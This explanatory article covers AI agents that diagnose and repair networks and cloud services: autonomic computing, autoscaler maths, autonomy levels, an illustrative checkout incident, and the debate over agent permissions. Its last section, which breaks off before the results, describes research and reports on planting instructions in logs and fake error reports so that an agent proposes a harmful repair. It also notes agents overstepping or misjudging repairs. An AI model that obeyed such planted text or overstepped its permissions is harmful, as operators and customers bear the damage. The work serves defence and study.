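# AI agents that repair and optimise networks and software: security assumptions and failure modes

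## How computer systems repair and tune themselves

An operational agent is an AI agent, built on a language model, that reads the state of a network or online service and proposes or makes changes to it. The language model only produces text, so engineers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a log search or a command that restarts a server, and letting it choose each step based on the last result. Operators of networks and cloud services have begun to use these agents to diagnose and resolve faults and to adjust settings for speed or cost, with or without a person's approval. The wish to automate this work and many of the mechanisms now used around the agents are much older than language models.

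### Autonomic computing

In a keynote address at Harvard in March 2001, Paul Horn, IBM's senior vice president of research, proposed computing systems that manage themselves. He called the idea autonomic computing, after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. In October IBM published a manifesto that named software complexity as the main obstacle to further progress in the industry. By then programs ran to tens of millions of lines of code, and companies needed skilled staff to install, configure, tune and maintain them.

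*The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, by the IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003), describes a system that works out how to reach a goal stated by an administrator. It lists four aims. Self-configuration means that components install and connect themselves according to a high-level policy. Self-optimisation means that the system continually adjusts its settings to improve performance or reduce cost; a large database could have hundreds of these settings, and few people knew how to tune them. Self-healing means that the system detects, diagnoses and repairs local faults, a job that could take a team of programmers weeks. Self-protection means that the system defends itself against attacks and against cascading failures, in which one fault sets off others.

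The design pairs each managed element (such as a server, database or printer) with a program called an autonomic manager, which repeatedly monitors the element, analyses the measurements, plans a change and executes it. All four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge about the system. Engineers call this kind of cycle a control loop: it repeatedly measures a system, compares it with a goal and changes it, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

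Kephart and Chess illustrated the cycle with an upgrade to an accounting system. The upgrade installs five new modules, and minutes later automatic tests find wrong output in three of them. The system immediately returns to its old version. Returning a system to its state before a change is called a rollback, and in this example it requires no diagnosis, only a failed test and an old version that still works. Afterwards, a diagnostic component combines the log files with a map of which module depends on which, infers that one of the three is at fault, and sends a report to a human developer, who fixes the code.

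Kephart and Chess expected automated functions to collect information for administrators at first, then suggest actions, and later make lower-level decisions and act on them as people's confidence grew. They argued that self-management would reduce human error but magnify the consequences of any mistake people made in stating the goals. They also warned that an attacker who altered a high-level policy would gain far more leverage than in an ordinary system, and thought that security research might need a new branch to prevent "the fraudulent persuasion of autonomic elements". That phrase was speculative in 2003, but it describes fairly well what an attacker does to an agent that takes instructions in plain language.

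### Loops that follow fixed rules

Many of the control loops in daily use are far simpler than IBM's vision. Kubernetes, a widely used cluster manager, runs programs across a pool of machines. Developers package each program, with whatever it needs to run, into an image. A running copy of an image is a container, and Kubernetes runs containers in units called pods. An engineer declares a desired state, such as "five copies of this program", and Kubernetes works to maintain it. Its maintainers say it restarts a container that fails, creates a replacement when a pod fails, and stops sending traffic to an unhealthy pod. Kubernetes monitors containers with small periodic tests. According to the trade publication TechTarget, it terminates and replaces a container that fails a "liveness" test, and stops sending requests to one that fails a "readiness" test.

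Kubernetes's maintainers acknowledge that a restart does not fix a fault in the application itself. If a program crashes whenever it processes a certain kind of order, Kubernetes will restart it, and it will crash again on the next order of that kind.

An autoscaler applies the same pattern to capacity. The one that Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* describes wakes every 15 seconds by default, reads a measurement such as average processor use, and computes how many copies of a program (replicas) should run:

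$$\text{desired replicas} = \left\lceil \text{current replicas} \times \frac{\text{current metric value}}{\text{desired metric value}} \right\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. With four replicas at 90 per cent processor use and a target of 60 per cent, the ratio is 1.5 and the autoscaler raises the count to six. If the ratio is within 0.1 of 1, the autoscaler leaves the count unchanged.

Much of the remaining design deals with bad or missing data. Suppose one of the four replicas stops reporting. Before adding capacity, the autoscaler counts that replica as using nothing, which lowers the average to 67.5 per cent and the ratio to 1.125, so it chooses five replicas instead of six. Before removing capacity, it counts that replica as exactly on target. Both assumptions make the change smaller. The autoscaler also limits flapping, in which the number of replicas keeps rising and falling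 as the measurement fluctuates. When reducing capacity, it uses the highest of its recommendations from the past five minutes.

A self-organising network is a mobile network that sets up, tunes and repairs its radio cells automatically. Such networks are too large for manual tuning to be practical. The overview in IEEE's *Self-organizing networks* matches the main functions to phases of a network's life: self-configuration when a new base station is installed, self-optimisation while the network runs, and self-healing when a fault develops. Under *TS 32.500 V10.1.0* (2010), a set of requirements from the standards body 3GPP, the management system gathers measurements from base stations and users' handsets, together with alarms. Functions that use this data include automatically listing neighbouring cells, starting up new base stations, and optimising coverage and capacity. For example, a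 crowded cell might move some callers to a neighbouring cell by changing the signal level at which phones switch.

Korhonen, writing for 3GPP, distinguishes functions that run in the radio cells from centralised functions. Those in the cells usually come from the cell's manufacturer. Centralised functions can coordinate load across a wide area, and they usually come from third parties because they have to work with several manufacturers' equipment. Hybrid networks use both.

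In all of these systems, an engineer chose the measurement, the goal and the possible actions in advance. That makes their behaviour fairly predictable but narrow. An autoscaler can respond to a slow service only by changing the number of replicas. If the slowness comes from a database that all the replicas share, adding replicas may increase the database's load.

### Telemetry and the control plane

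A control loop monitors the system it controls only through telemetry, which consists of the logs, metrics and request traces that the system records about itself. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 183 papers on language models in IT operations, define metrics as numerical measurements, such as processor use or network delay, and logs as records of events, including error messages and user activity. A trace follows one request through the services that handle it and helps engineers see where it was delayed.

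Metrics, logs and traces each give incomplete information about a system. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of operational agents, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, that different failures can produce much the same curve in a metric. Logs carry more context, but their format varies between programs. Tracing systems commonly record only a sample of requests, and a trace can break off where one service fails to pass the request's identifier to another. Zhang and colleagues note that metrics also often go missing in transmission or storage even when nothing is wrong with the service.

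The loop takes telemetry as input and usually acts through the control plane, the part of a network or cloud that configures and directs the data plane, which carries users' traffic. In a router, the control plane selects routes and the data plane forwards packets along them. The Kubernetes autoscaler runs inside the cluster's control plane. A fault in one data-plane machine tends to affect that machine's users, whereas a wrong instruction from the control plane can reach every machine that applies it. The blast radius of a change or failure is the portion of the system it can affect.

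Bilal and colleagues put both sides into a compact model, which in simplified notation reads:

$$s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s, a), \qquad o \sim O(\cdot \mid s), \qquad a \in A_k$$

Here $s$ is the system's true current state, which nobody observes directly, and $s'$ is the next state. The telemetry $o$ is an incomplete and noisy record of $s$. The action $a$ and the current state $s$ together determine the probability of each possible $s'$. The last term restricts $a$ to the actions that the agent's level of authority, $k$, allows. An agent can reason soundly and still go wrong, because it reasons from $o$ but the effect of its action depends on $s$.

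### What a language model changes

Machine-learning tools came after fixed rules and before language models. The research firm Gartner named them AIOps, for "artificial intelligence for IT operations", in 2016. Zhang and colleagues list four weaknesses of these tools. They needed elaborate data preparation, especially for logs and traces. Engineers tuned each model to one software system, and its accuracy could drop sharply after even a minor change to that system. Each model did only one task, so finding the faulty component and finding the cause of the fault could require two models. Most of the work on repair went no further than routing an incident to the right team or recommending a solution.

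A language model eases several of these limits. It can read free text, including the tickets, manuals, notes on code changes and runbooks (written procedures for handling known problems) that contain much of what an engineer needs during a fault. It can form several hypotheses about the fault, choose a query that would distinguish between them, and revise the list after seeing the answer. Zhang and colleagues add that it can write scripts and call external tools. Unlike an autoscaler, an agent can therefore attempt to repair a fault for which nobody wrote a rule.

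The same flexibility removes a safeguard. The autoscaler can only set the number of replicas, using a formula that an engineer can read, whereas an agent may issue any command that its tools accept. The agent's inputs also include text from people outside the company, such as a customer's complaint pasted into a ticket. Misread dashboards, outdated manuals and vague objectives can all lead it to change a live system. Bilal and colleagues therefore favour combining the language model with older methods, such as dependency graphs that map how faults spread. The older methods provide structure that can be checked, and the model queries them and drafts a proposal.

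### Four levels of autonomy

How dangerous an agent's mistake can be depends on its tools at least as much as on the model behind it. Bilal and colleagues accordingly define an autonomy level by permissions:

$$\text{autonomy level} = (\text{read tools},\ \text{write tools},\ \text{mandatory checks})$$

The three items in the definition are the tools the agent may use to read, the tools it may use to propose or make changes, and the mandatory checks, or gates, that it cannot bypass. The definition does not include intelligence, so the same model is at a low level when it can only search logs and at a high level when it can run a command that reconfigures routers.

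| Level | Reading | Changing | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only assistant | Search, retrieval, summaries, suggested queries | None | Citation of sources, removal of sensitive data, rate limits |
| Analyst with tools | The same, plus telemetry queries and diagnostic tools | No unsupervised changes | Citation of tool results, rules for stopping, escalation to a person |
| Planner with limited write access | The same | Drafts changes; carries out a short list of approved actions | Policy and invariant checks, narrow permissions, staged rollout, a rollback plan |
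| Closed-loop controller | Continuous monitoring | Acts continuously within a narrow range | Strict limits on actions, automatic rollback, periodic audits |

An invariant (third row) is a property that must hold before, during and after every change, such as "these two networks stay separate". A mistaken agent at the lower levels mostly wastes time and misleads people, but one at the upper levels can take a service down. Bilal and colleagues find less published evidence at the levels where agents have more authority, and argue that the checks must become stronger at each level. They add that even a correct check protects only the properties its designers modelled, and can pass a harmful change if the evidence behind the change is out of date.

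### A slow checkout, step by step

Bilal and colleagues describe an incident in which a service slows down after a routine deployment (the installation of a new software version). As an illustration, a fictional online shop runs its checkout service on ten servers and wants 99 of every 100 requests to finish within 800 milliseconds. At 14:00 an automated pipeline starts installing version 42, one server after another. At 14:10, with eight servers on the new version, an alert fires because the slowest one per cent of requests now take more than three seconds. The shop uses an agent at the third level. It may query telemetry and read the deployment record and the runbooks, and it may roll back the checkout service once the engineer on call approves.

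The agent starts from the alert, so it relies on an unchecked figure. The figure comes from timers on the servers, so it leaves out delays between the server and the customer's browser. It could also be wrong because a collector failed or someone manipulated the telemetry.

Next the agent looks for recent changes. The deployment record shows only version 42 that day. The record covers only changes made through the pipeline, so the agent cannot know whether a colleague altered a database setting by hand at 13:55. It then queries the telemetry. Average processor use has fallen from its usual 60 per cent to 35. Traces of slow requests show long waits for a database connection, and the same time-out message recurs in the logs. A runbook recommends a rollback for this pattern. The agent has not checked whether the sampled traces resemble the rest of the traffic, or whether the runbook still fits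 the system.

Three explanations remain. Version 42 may hold its database connections too long, the database may be slow for everyone, or unusually many customers may be arriving. The two servers still running version 41 help to distinguish between these explanations, because each server has its own pool of connections. They respond in 300 milliseconds, which is evidence against a slow database and points to the new version. This is stronger evidence than the fact that the trouble began after the deployment, but it assumes that the two old servers receive the same mix of orders as the other eight. If the traffic router sends them only small baskets, they would be fast even if version 42 were not at fault.

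The agent now proposes a rollback to version 41. In the format that Bilal and colleagues recommend, the engineer receives the exact change, its preconditions, the check results, a staged rollout plan, the conditions for backing out, and pointers to the evidence. The agent assumes that version 41 can still run. If version 42 has been saving orders in a new format since 14:00, the old version may be unable to read them. The agent also assumes that its rollback command affects only the checkout service, which depends on how someone set up the agent's credentials, perhaps months earlier.

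Requiring an engineer's approval adds another unchecked assumption, that she will examine the evidence behind the agent's plan. She has a few minutes and a tidy summary. If she approves without opening the evidence, she has checked only that the agent's account is coherent. The plan also depends on her being able to finish the job by hand if the agent stops halfway.

The agent applies the change to one server first and watches it, a practice called a canary release. The server recovers, so the agent applies the change to the rest. Meanwhile, the ten servers have been using only 35 per cent of their processor capacity because they were waiting for a database. The autoscaler's target is 60 per cent, so it calculates 10 × 35/60, rounds up to six servers, and removes four. Once the rollback succeeds, the remaining six must handle traffic that used to keep ten servers 60 per cent busy, which takes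 all their capacity. The agent's plan did not allow for another controller changing the same service.

Suppose the autoscaler restores the missing servers within a few minutes. At 14:30 the slowest one per cent of requests take 400 milliseconds, so the agent confirms the repair and closes the incident. It has checked only response time, the only measure in the operator's target. If version 41 immediately returns an error for every order saved in the new format, those requests also finish quickly, but the customers cannot pay. A count of completed orders would reveal the problem.

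## How much an agent should be allowed to do: the main views

The agent in the checkout example could query telemetry freely but needed an engineer's approval to roll back a service. People who run and study such systems disagree about this arrangement. Some would drop the approval for most incidents, because waking an engineer takes time and often changes nothing. Others would take away the rollback command and have the agent only investigate. A group of academic researchers would let the agent keep the command if a separate program checks every use of it. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, expects that agents with such commands will some day make a bad outage much worse.

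### Agents act first and call people last

Companies that run online services usually keep an engineer on call to respond to alerts. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that this arrangement exists to ration human attention. Teams set alert thresholds according to what is worth waking someone for. They draw graphs because nobody can read millions of measurements, and they write runbooks so that whoever is on call can do what an expert would. This made sense while only a person could investigate an incident, which Tane thinks is no longer the case. He has founded a company, polylane, on that premise.

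He also says that coding agents now write most new software, and that he has seen teams in which one engineer submits ten or more pull requests (proposed code changes) a day. He argues that more changes bring more faults, but people still search for each cause at human speed, so much of the time saved in writing software goes into repairing it.

Tane would put agents first in the on-call rotation and let them page a person. There would be thousands of automated checks, because an agent can investigate signals too weak to justify waking anyone, such as a 3 per cent rise in the response time of the slowest requests. The agent would close false alarms and record its reasons. If a fault is real, it would test several hypotheses in parallel, then either repair the fault or page an engineer with the evidence it has gathered. He wants agents to investigate changes in the same way before they go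 live. An agent would read each pull request, list the ways it could harm the running service (such as by locking a database table that customers are using), and test each one against live telemetry.

This scheme gives people a larger role than the essay's title suggests. Tane wants an investigation to end in a pull request, with the evidence attached, for an engineer to accept or reject. He also allows for automated repair but doesn't specify which repairs could skip approval. He would give agents more freedom in triage, the sorting of alerts by whether they are real and urgent. But wrongly closing a real alert can do as much damage as a bad repair, and no engineer will notice unless someone reads the closed alerts.

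Tane suggests that teams start with their noisiest alert, the one everybody acknowledges without reading. For two weeks, an agent with read access posts its conclusion before any engineer looks, and the team counts how often an engineer reached a conclusion the agent had not. The trial is easy to run and nearly harmless, but a good result would prove little. An alert everybody ignores is probably false most of the time, so an agent could score well by always dismissing it. The engineers also see the agent's answer before forming their own.

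Companies that already use agents in this way report partial success. Itiel Shwartz, co-founder of Komodor, estimates in TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding* that the agent his company sells resolves about 30 per cent of cases alone and only informs a person. LaunchDarkly, a software company, connected three agents and found the handoffs between them harder than any of their individual jobs. In an early version, one agent triggered the next by posting a message in the chat program Slack and adding an emoji. The trigger was unreliable, and when it failed, the whole chain stalled without leaving a ticket. The company now routes every handoff through its ticketing system.

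*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system that repairs a major cloud provider's network without waiting for a person. Malik works at Microsoft Azure Networking but does not name the provider. He justifies the approach by scale, arguing that the number of incidents grows at least as fast as the network, that the number of engineers cannot keep up, and that a fault can spread within seconds while a person needs minutes or hours to investigate.

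Malik's design divides the work among four agents. An intake agent classifies the incident and decides whether the system may handle it. A planning agent identifies the likely cause and writes a plan with success criteria and conditions for aborting. An execution agent locks the devices, records their state and applies the steps one at a time. A verification agent then runs health checks, watches for the problem to return, and rolls the change back if the checks fail. The plans draw on playbooks that the system builds by recording how engineers resolve incidents, extracting the common pattern and testing it on historical data.

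Malik regards the language model's randomness as fundamentally at odds with safety-critical work, so his system runs fixed checks on every plan and requires several independent runs to agree on critical decisions. Each agent may act on only certain devices, and the system limits how many it can change at once and how often. Before each repair, the system works out which customers a failure would affect, whether enough spare equipment remains, and whether other work in progress could compound the damage. If the estimated blast radius exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the action and calls a person.

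The agent gains authority in five steps. It first suggests actions, then acts with prior approval, then acts subject to later review, then handles approved categories of incident without a person, and finally may refine its own procedures. Promotion depends on sustained results in five measures: success rate, time to resolution, share of unnecessary or incorrect actions, frequency of rollbacks, and how often people overrule the agent. An agent that fails repeatedly in one category is demoted for that category, and a general rise in failures can return the whole system to only suggesting actions.

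After several months of gradual deployment Malik reports excellent results, but without most of the figures that a reader would need to judge them.

| Reported outcome | Missing information |
|---|---|
| Over 90 per cent of incidents resolved without a person, for well-understood failures | Number of incidents, and the share of all incidents that these failures make up |
| Resolution in minutes instead of hours | How he calculated the human baseline |
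| Unneeded repairs in under 5 per cent of cases, none with visible effects on customers | Number of repairs, and who judged them unneeded |
| No critical incidents | What counts as critical, and how many harmful plans the checks blocked |
| Rollbacks in a small percentage of attempts, all within the time limit | The percentage and the time limit |
| No action exceeded its predicted blast radius | How large the predictions were |

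These gaps could considerably change how the results should be interpreted. If well-understood failures made up 40 per cent of all incidents, a 90 per cent success rate on them would cover only 36 per cent of incidents. If the system made 10,000 repairs a month, a 5 per cent error rate would mean 500 needless changes to a live network. All the results are self-reported. Malik acknowledges that the system handles only some types of incident, and that work is still under way on faults spanning both the network and the computers attached to it.

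AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends a similar scheme, in which agents earn wider permissions through sustained reliability and lose them when performance degrades. AWS argues that full access is risky because agents fail unpredictably, while read-only access leaves most of their value unused. Earned trust has a statistical weakness, however. Suppose each action independently has a probability $p$ of doing serious harm. The chance of $n$ harmless actions in a row is

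$$(1-p)^n, \qquad \text{for example} \quad (1-0.01)^{300} \approx 0.05$$

An agent that does serious harm once in every hundred actions has about a 5 per cent chance of a clean record after 300 actions. The calculation assumes that future incidents resemble past ones. Most of an agent's record comes from common incidents, so it may be a poor guide to how the agent will behave in a rare one.

### Agents investigate and people decide

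*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) is an inside account of how the team that runs the servers for Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, uses Kiro itself to investigate server faults. At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm fired because responses from one of Kiro's language models were stalling halfway. Thirteen minutes and 35 seconds later, the agent had posted a diagnosis on the ticket. It attributed the stalls to either a bug or capacity scaling, reported that customers were affected, and ruled out the competing explanations. It also recommended a next step and linked each claim to the query behind it. The engineer on call read the brief, considered the choice it left open, and replied with one sentence.

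Somarouthu thinks that triage suits an agent because it is a search among hypotheses, in which each answer determines the next query. A dip in availability might come from a capacity shortage, fraud, a bad deployment or a badly tuned alarm, and the evidence for each is in a different place. The work is also mostly reading (96.9 per cent of the agent's tool calls are read-only), which is safe and easy to run in parallel.

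A week earlier the agent had investigated an alarm that looked like a capacity shortage across an entire model. It matched every error to the record of where the request had been sent, and found that 96.5 per cent of the errors came from two isolated groups of servers. The other groups had none. This pattern pointed to uneven quotas and led to a hidden bug in software the team depended on. Somarouthu writes that an engineer could have done the same, but not on a weekend night, in the middle of an incident and across dozens of accounts.

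The team runs a separate agent session for each ticket. The agent starts each session with an index of 107 playbooks and loads a playbook's full text only when the ticket matches it. For ambiguous judgements, the agent queries models from three providers and gathers more evidence if their answers differ.

The agent is not allowed to repair the service. Its AWS accounts are read-only, so it cannot restart a server or raise a quota, and the engineer decides what to do after the diagnosis. The agent also drafts playbooks, which engineers review. Somarouthu argues that a team can put the few calls that make changes behind a gate.

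The number of calls is a poor measure of their consequences, though. The agent posts to tickets, corrects documents that misled it, and adds to a store of lessons that every later session receives. Somarouthu reports that the pipeline for capturing lessons once accepted whatever text was pending. An agent with no control over the live service could therefore still spoil later investigations and the decisions people base on them.

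Other engineers set a similar limit. Alex Palcuie works on reliability at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026) calls the model superhuman at observing logs and traces, but finds that it confuses correlation with causation when looking for a root cause. An agent could make the same mistake in the checkout example by blaming the deployment that came just before the slowdown. Palcuie concludes that automated responders cannot yet replace human judgement.

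Junghun Kim, an engineer at the video game publisher Krafton, gives a different reason in TechTarget's *Datadog shops*. Agents can still misjudge an incident, and he considers the risk too high when the action is critical and hard to roll back. Krafton hopes to reach autonomous response eventually, but for now its agents help people debug, draft runbooks and write up incidents. The company's average repair time has fallen from 53.5 minutes to 10.3, and its average detection time from 8.8 minutes to 1.6. Kim credits the response process Krafton built over nine years, not "AI magic". His figures cannot isolate the effect of any single change, but they show that a company can shorten its outages considerably while people keep control of the repairs.

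Tane would object that an engineer still has to wake up. He describes putting an AI summary at the top of an alert as the easy option, which preserves the old routine. Kiro's agent does far more than summarise, but someone was still on duty at 2:46 on a Sunday morning. Keeping a person on duty is worthwhile only if she sometimes disagrees with the agent's conclusion.

### Agents act only within independently enforced limits

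Bilal and colleagues accept that some agents will make changes, but only under what they call an operational assurance contract. Each autonomy level $k$ has its own contract, with five clauses:

$$C_k = (T_k,\ R_k,\ G_k,\ U_k,\ B_k)$$

$T_k$ lists the permitted tools in three groups: those that read, those that propose and those that execute. Separating proposals from execution lets an agent draft a change without being able to apply it. Bilal and colleagues prefer giving an agent narrow commands rather than general access to a server's command line. The agent in the checkout example might have a command that returns the checkout service to its previous version and does nothing else.

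$R_k$ is the evidence that the agent must collect before it reaches a conclusion or acts. For an agent with limited write access, this includes evidence that a rollback is possible and an estimate of the risk. A record $E$ of every tool call and its output lets a reviewer see what the agent examined. The agent may use untrusted text, such as a chat log, to form a hypothesis, but not to justify a change without an independent check. For the online shop, this clause could require proof that version 41 can read the orders saved since 14:00.

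$G_k$ contains the gates, which decide whether a proposed action $a$ may go ahead:

$$g_k(a, E, \Pi, I) \in \{0, 1\}$$

The gate returns 1 only if the operator's policy $\Pi$ permits the action, the required evidence supports it, and it preserves the invariants $I$. Bilal and colleagues call this boundary between proposal and execution the verification wall. It has to sit outside the model so that the agent's own reasoning cannot override it. Network engineers already have tools that could be used for this. Batfish calculates how a network would forward traffic under a proposed configuration, and VeriFlow sits between a network's controller and its devices and blocks unsafe rules.

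$U_k$ sets out how the agent applies a change in stages, what triggers a rollback, how long the result is monitored, and what goes into a signed record. For the shop, it might require the agent to change one server first, then wait ten minutes, during which the number of completed orders must not fall.

$B_k$ limits the number of tool calls, the amount of text processed, the time spent and the risk. The risk limit reads

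$$\Pr(\text{the action breaks a policy or an invariant}) \le \varepsilon$$

An operator has to estimate this probability on a declared set of incidents, using an independent method to detect violations. The language model may not set its own threshold. The agent must stop and either escalate or roll back when a budget runs out, required evidence is missing, a gate fails or observations keep contradicting one another.

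An agent satisfies the contract if the record of its work meets all of these conditions. An agent that repairs the fault can still break the contract, for instance by skipping a required query and guessing correctly. It can also satisfy the contract after stopping early and calling an engineer. Unlike a plain success rate, this scoring doesn't reward lucky guesses.

The contract could have prevented the lost orders in the checkout example only if someone had thought to require the proof about the order format. It would have dealt with the autoscaler only if a condition had covered other programs that change the same service. Writing the clauses therefore takes much of the foresight that the operators lacked. Malik's system already has several of the same elements, including narrow permissions, fixed checks and automatic rollback. Bilal and colleagues differ from him mainly in how much independent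 evidence they want before an agent gains more authority.

That evidence is thin. Their review covers 185 sources up to 28 August 2026, but only 28 directly evaluate a language model on operational work. Thirteen of those describe working operational systems, which the table sorts by autonomy level and by where their developers tried them.

| Autonomy level | Systems | Setting of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
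| Read-only assistant | 1 | Production |
| Analyst with tools | 7 | Five in production, one in a controlled setting, one early live prototype |
| Planner with limited write access | 5 | One operational case, four in controlled settings |
| Closed-loop controller | 0 | None |

Most of the read-only systems have been used on real incidents, while most of those with write access have been used only on incidents staged by researchers. None of the 13 evaluations covered the full sequence of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback. None included an independently assessed rollback mechanism either, although most arguments for write access depend on one.

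Bilal and colleagues did not have two people screen and code the sources independently, and they did not register a protocol in advance. They note that companies describe some of their systems only in engineering reports or product documents, or not at all, so unpublished tests may exist. They propose the contract as a template for design and reporting, and no operator has yet shown that following it reduces outages.

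### Added automation makes rare failures worse

Hochstein answered Tane a day later. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, treats an agent on call as a new control system and starts from Ashby's law, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. The more states of a system a controller has to handle, the more complex the controller must be. In a simple version, $D$ kinds of disturbance can strike a system and the controller has $R$ possible responses. If no single response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances, then

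$$\text{number of distinct outcomes} \ge \frac{D}{R}$$

If a controller has only one response to twelve disturbances, the system can end up in twelve conditions. To keep the system in one healthy condition, the controller needs at least twelve responses. An autoscaler has too few responses to repair most faults, whereas a language model with many tools might have enough. Hochstein grants that agents are, in principle, complex enough to attempt such repairs.

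Hochstein sees the same complexity as the danger. The more complex a system becomes, the harder it is for a person to work out what it is doing. This matters little until the system enters a state that the automation cannot handle. He argues that unexpected behaviour in complex control systems contributes to the worst failures, citing the loss of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. In the 737 MAX accidents, a flight-control program acted on readings from a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

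He thinks better models will not necessarily help, because he expects agents to become harder to predict as they become more capable. People are complex too, but engineers know how to predict the colleagues they work with. He takes the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as evidence that agents can pursue their goals in ways no human colleague would.

Hochstein expects that some teams will adopt Tane's proposal, let their agents change live systems without asking, and see many incidents end well as a result. When a complicated fault occurs that the agents cannot repair, Tane expects them to page an engineer. Hochstein fears that they will first attempt a repair and make matters worse, perhaps several times. The engineers would then arrive late and have to understand the original fault, the effects of each failed repair and the behaviour of the agents, which may still be making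 changes. He can imagine the engineers fighting the agents for control of the system.

Hochstein argues from older forms of automation. The aircraft programs he refers to followed fixed rules, and he gives no example of this happening with an operational agent. But his argument does identify a weakness in both Tane's and Malik's schemes, which depend on the agent recognising that an incident is beyond it. Malik's agents call a person when their confidence is low or when statistical tests mark the incident as unusual. Neither check would catch a new fault that looks like a familiar one.

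Tane and Hochstein could both be right about the consequences. Suppose an agent shortens 200 ordinary incidents a year by 40 minutes each and lengthens one severe outage by ten hours. The total duration of all incidents falls by more than 120 hours. But suppose each ordinary incident affects one customer in a thousand, while the severe outage affects everyone. Weighted by customers, the agent saves the equivalent of 8 minutes of an outage affecting every customer and adds 600. Average repair times, which Tane's supporters and Malik would naturally cite, cannot show this. Hochstein proposes no limit on agents' permissions, but an operator who accepted his argument would judge an agent mainly by how it performs in the most severe incidents.

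### Seven assumptions on which the views part

1. **The agent's data are true.** A read-only agent depends on this as much as one that makes repairs, because false telemetry can mislead the engineer who reads its brief. Bilal and colleagues would require independent confirmation before any change.

2. **Its diagnosis is right.** Tane and Malik think that agents are accurate enough to act on common faults. Palcuie sees them mistake correlation for causation, and the Kiro team leaves the final judgement to an engineer.

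3. **Its objective is sound.** Malik promotes agents on measures such as success rate and speed, so everything depends on whether a repair that passes its checks has really restored the service.

4. **Its permissions are bounded.** The Kiro team relies on read-only accounts, while Malik and Bilal and colleagues rely on limits around each action. All of them assume that the limits hold in practice.

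5. **Its changes are reversible.** Malik requires this of every action. Kim keeps agents away from critical repairs because some are hard to undo, and Bilal and colleagues found no independent test of an agent's rollback.

6. **Its interaction with other controllers is safe.** Malik's system checks for other work in progress, but he has not solved coordination between separate autonomous systems. The autoscaler in the checkout example needed no fault of its own to do harm.

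7. **People can take over.** Tane expects an engineer to receive a hard incident with the evidence in order. Hochstein expects her to receive it after the agent has already changed the system, perhaps while it is still doing so.

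## Whether the agent can trust what it reads

The agent in the checkout example treated its alert, traces and logs as a true record of the shop's servers, even though strangers write part of that record. When someone tries to log in with a username that doesn't exist, the login service typically copies the name into its error log so that an engineer can see what went wrong. Anyone who can reach the login page can therefore choose some of the words that the agent later reads. Telemetry manipulation means making a system record misleading data, through this opening or any other, so that whoever reads the data acts wrongly.

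### How outsiders write into the logs

Besides the address of a page, a web request usually includes the name and version of the browser, the page the visitor came from, and sometimes a search term or the contents of a form. The sender's software fills in these fields and can put any text in them. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, note that cloud providers record these values word for word, along with the names that users give to stored files. They want agents to treat these fields differently from those the provider determines itself, such as the credential behind a request. Their prototype, which investigates break-ins to decoy storage, does not yet protect its language model in this way.

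An outsider can most reliably get text into the logs an agent reads by causing an error. A well-designed application records a failed request in detail, including the input that contributed to the failure, because engineers need that input to find the fault.

Attackers forged log entries long before language models existed, mostly to hide their activity from investigators. Those forgeries often broke the log's format, for example by adding a false line, and strict formatting rules could stop them. A language model creates a different problem. It receives evidence and instructions as one stream of text, so a sentence inside a correctly formatted username field can change what it does next. Placing text in a model's input to change its behaviour is called prompt injection, and it is indirect when the text comes from material the model retrieves.

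Some monitoring services accept error reports from the public. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* describes how the security firm Tenet exploited this in the monitoring service Sentry. A website that uses Sentry has an identifier for submitting errors, and anyone who finds the identifier can submit a false error. According to SC Media, Tenet found nearly 2,400 exposed identifiers in places like website code and public software repositories.

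### From a public request to a harmful repair

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested how far such an outsider could manipulate an operational agent. They released a preprint in August 2025 and later presented the work at the USENIX Security conference. Their attacker can use only the service's public interface and does not know which language model the agent uses, which inputs end up in the telemetry, or whether an engineer approves the repairs. The operator is unaware of this kind of attack.

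The attack requires only that the operator uses an agent, the service is open to the public, and at least one telemetry record contains data from outside the system.

The planted text reaches the agent through the operator's own systems. The attacker first learns what is visible from outside, such as the web server's software version, then sends requests that will fail, with the text in fields the service might record. The service logs the failures with some of the text, and the burst of errors triggers an alert that starts the agent. While investigating, the agent reads the planted text among genuine records and proposes a repair. If an engineer or another program carries out the repair, it opens a weakness that the attacker can use.

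The attacker's text contains a false cause for the errors and a repair that would follow from it. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking. Reward hacking normally means that an AI system finds an easy way to satisfy its stated goal without doing the intended job, but here the attacker supplies the easy way.

The applications in these tests had no fault, and the attacker's own stream of bad requests caused each alert. The planted explanation was probably easier to believe because there was no real fault to find. An agent investigating a real outage would have more evidence of another cause, although its operator would also be in a greater hurry.

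In one demonstration, 120 requests to a social-networking application produced 29 tainted records, meaning records that contained the planted text. That is well below the average for the same application in the main trials, about 75 tainted records per 100 requests, and the paper does not explain the gap. The averages for a hotel-booking service and an online shop were 22 and 5.5 per 100 requests. A single request can leave several tainted records, and the attacker does not need many, provided the agent opens one.

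In one run against the social network, the agent made four queries about metrics, then fetched the web server's logs, which contained the planted text, and finally looked at traces. It accepted the false cause given in that text and recommended installing software from a source the attacker had named. It also looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker's text did not mention, and included it in the diagnosis. That true detail made the false explanation look better researched and could help it get past a human reviewer.

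### How often the attack worked

Pasquini and colleagues attacked two agent designs in AIOpsLab, a collection of test applications for operational agents. The three applications, SocialNet, AstronomyShop and HotelReservation, each consist of many small services that call one another. ReAct, the first design, alternates between reasoning and using tools. Flash, the second, also supervises the workflow and can use lessons from earlier failures. The team ran each design on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

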